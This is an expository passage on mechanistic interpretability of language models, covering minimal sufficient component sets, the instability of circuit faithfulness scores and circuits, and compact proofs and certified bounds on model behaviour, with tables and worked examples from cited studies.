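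Oskin's search looks for the smallest set of components that can produce a single prediction. It starts with the top contributors whose removal would change the predicted token. At the position where the model makes the prediction, it keeps these components, sets every other neuron and attention channel to zero, and recomputes the kept components. If the model now predicts a different token, the search finds the kept component whose contribution has fallen the most and adds the earlier components that supply it. Once the model predicts the original token again, the search drops every component not needed for that prediction.

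In the model that Oskin trained, the median set had 8 components out of 46,080. Across 115 predictions, eight random components never produced the token, and the eight largest contributors produced it in 7 percent. Reaching 90 percent of the net contribution typically took 53 components, and changing the prediction required removing 13. The number of components "behind" a prediction therefore depends on which of these three measurements we use.

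The search often fails. The table excludes predictions that the token embedding produces alone, because any set would pass the test on those.

| Model | Predictions for which the search found a set | Median size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 96% | 16 |
| GPT-2 124M | 92% | 6 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 89% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 3 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 40% | 6 |

A failure means the search reached its round limit, so a small set may still exist. The median sizes cover only the successes, and for the last two models they leave out more than half of the predictions. If the search fails more often on predictions that need many components, the typical set is larger than the table's medians.

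The sets are also not unique. Oskin repeated the search from random starting components and compared pairs of the resulting sets by their Jaccard index, the number of components the two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average was 0.31, and a fifth of the pairs shared no components. A sufficient set is therefore one way for the model to produce the token, but it may not be the way the intact model uses. The model also still processes the rest of the text normally, so attention channels in the set can bring in information that thousands of other components computed at earlier positions.

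### How stable faithfulness scores are

Most circuit studies measure faithfulness with a ratio. They replace everything outside the circuit with its values on an altered prompt, then measure how much the circuit's output changes between the altered and the original prompt. They divide this change by the full model's change, so a circuit that reproduces the full model's change scores 1.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that this ratio can be very unstable on single prompts. They report its distance from 1, so lower is better. For one prompt about subject-verb agreement, a GPT-2 circuit with 31 edges scored 0.267, while larger circuits scored as high as 80.

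Extreme scores usually come from a small denominator. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.2, the score is $|1 - 20| = 19$, although the two changes differ by only 0.19. If the full model's output changes by 0.9 and the circuit's by 0.5, the score is much better, at 0.44, although the difference is larger, at 0.4. Wu and colleagues found this pattern across their tasks and consider the extreme scores largely harmless. Reporting the difference next to the ratio would make such cases easy to recognize.

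The circuits themselves also vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly searched for circuits in three models on three tasks, changing the prompts each time. They measured how much the circuits' edges overlapped and on what share of prompts a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| What changed | Average overlap of circuits | Average error |
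|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn again from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Changing the search method had an even larger effect. For sentences that should be completed with a later year, six of seven settings produced circuits with errors of 19 or 20 percent in a small Llama model. One of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit, so circuits with nearly the same error can have almost no edges in common. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

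Some of this instability comes from how the methods score edges. A common method scores an edge by multiplying the total change in its activation by the average slope of the output. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which multiplies each small change by the slope at that point and adds up the results. Suppose an activation follows $\alpha^2$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and the output is the activation squared. The output rises by 1, which matches the conductance score, while the common method gives 2/3. In Wu and colleagues' tests, circuits found with conductance were at least as stable under resampling as those found with the common method, and often more stable.

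Better scores can't remove differences that exist in the model. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately, GPT-2's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues report high overlap for paraphrases, but they averaged scores over whole datasets before choosing edges, which can hide such groups.

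*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when it mixes different mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on remembering which object is in which box. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Searching on an equal mixture of both tasks produced a single circuit of the same size that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task.

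The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether each variant's circuit worked on another. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs, just one did in 86, and neither did in 7. A path account found on one set of prompts therefore needs testing on other phrasings before it counts as an account of the task.

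### Proof as a test

A proof can cover all inputs and assume the worst replacement value, whereas every test described so far samples inputs and chooses a replacement. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92 percent.

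The path expansion splits such a model into the attention scores, the head's logit term and the direct path. The scores rise steadily with the size of the number, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it. The head's logit term copies whatever number the head attends to. The direct path and the terms that depend on position are small.

To turn this account into a proof, the researchers derive a lower bound on accuracy from the weights. They assume that each part the account doesn't explain takes the value that would hurt accuracy most. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

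| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2^47 |
| Split into path terms, check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Bound the path terms separately | 34.9% | 2^21 |
| The same, but with shared variation moved between terms | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Also reduce the score table to its main direction | 67.5% | 2^22 |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on all the simpler inputs that one can build from an input's numbers, it is also right on that input.

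Shorter proofs have to bound the terms separately, which can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one term is 0 when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, and another term is 10 when it is even and 0 when it is odd. Their sum is always 10, but their separate minimums add up to 0. Moving the part of the second term that depends on the largest number into the first gives the correct minimum of 10. This regrouping raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 percent without changing the account of the model. A weak guarantee can therefore come from a loose bound or from a wrong account.

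Some evidence suggests that the guarantees also track faithfulness. Some proofs treat the score table as having only one important direction. Among such proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for models in which that direction dominated more strongly.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning. The score table is a product of four matrices, and its main direction is about 620 times as strong as the next. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which was too loose for the proof to guarantee anything.

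An error bound based only on the sizes of each matrix's main part and error can be far larger than the actual error. Suppose each of four matrices multiplies one main direction by 10 and every other direction by 1, and the main directions line up. The product multiplies the main direction by 10,000 and everything else by 1, so keeping only the main direction leaves an error of 1. If we know only that each matrix has a main part of size 10 and an error of size 1, we have to allow for errors that feed into the main parts of the other matrices, and the bound is $11^4 - 10^4 = 4{,}641$. A path expansion of a deep model multiplies many more than four matrices, so the gap can be even larger.

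*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together. A practical difficulty is that people have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct one from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. If layer $l$ can stretch an error by at most a factor $K_l$, the error bound grows as

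$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $\delta_l$ is the new error that the description introduces at that layer. With $K_l = 2$ and $\delta_l = 0.01$, the bound reaches 41 after 12 layers. The researchers got no useful guarantee for a whole model, although their bounds were informative within a single MLP layer.

Part of $\delta_l$ arises because several features act on the same neuron. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 percent of the total feature input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap raised the share to 60 percent, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the activations almost as well. In one MLP layer, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full description recovered when the crosscoder was trained with a moderate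 penalty on overlap, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

A narrower guarantee covers only inputs close to a given one. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute how a transformer's attention can change under any perturbation up to a set size. They can certify, for example, that the same tokens receive the most attention throughout that range. For a path account with frozen attention patterns, such a certificate would show how far the input can move from the original before the main sources of information could change.
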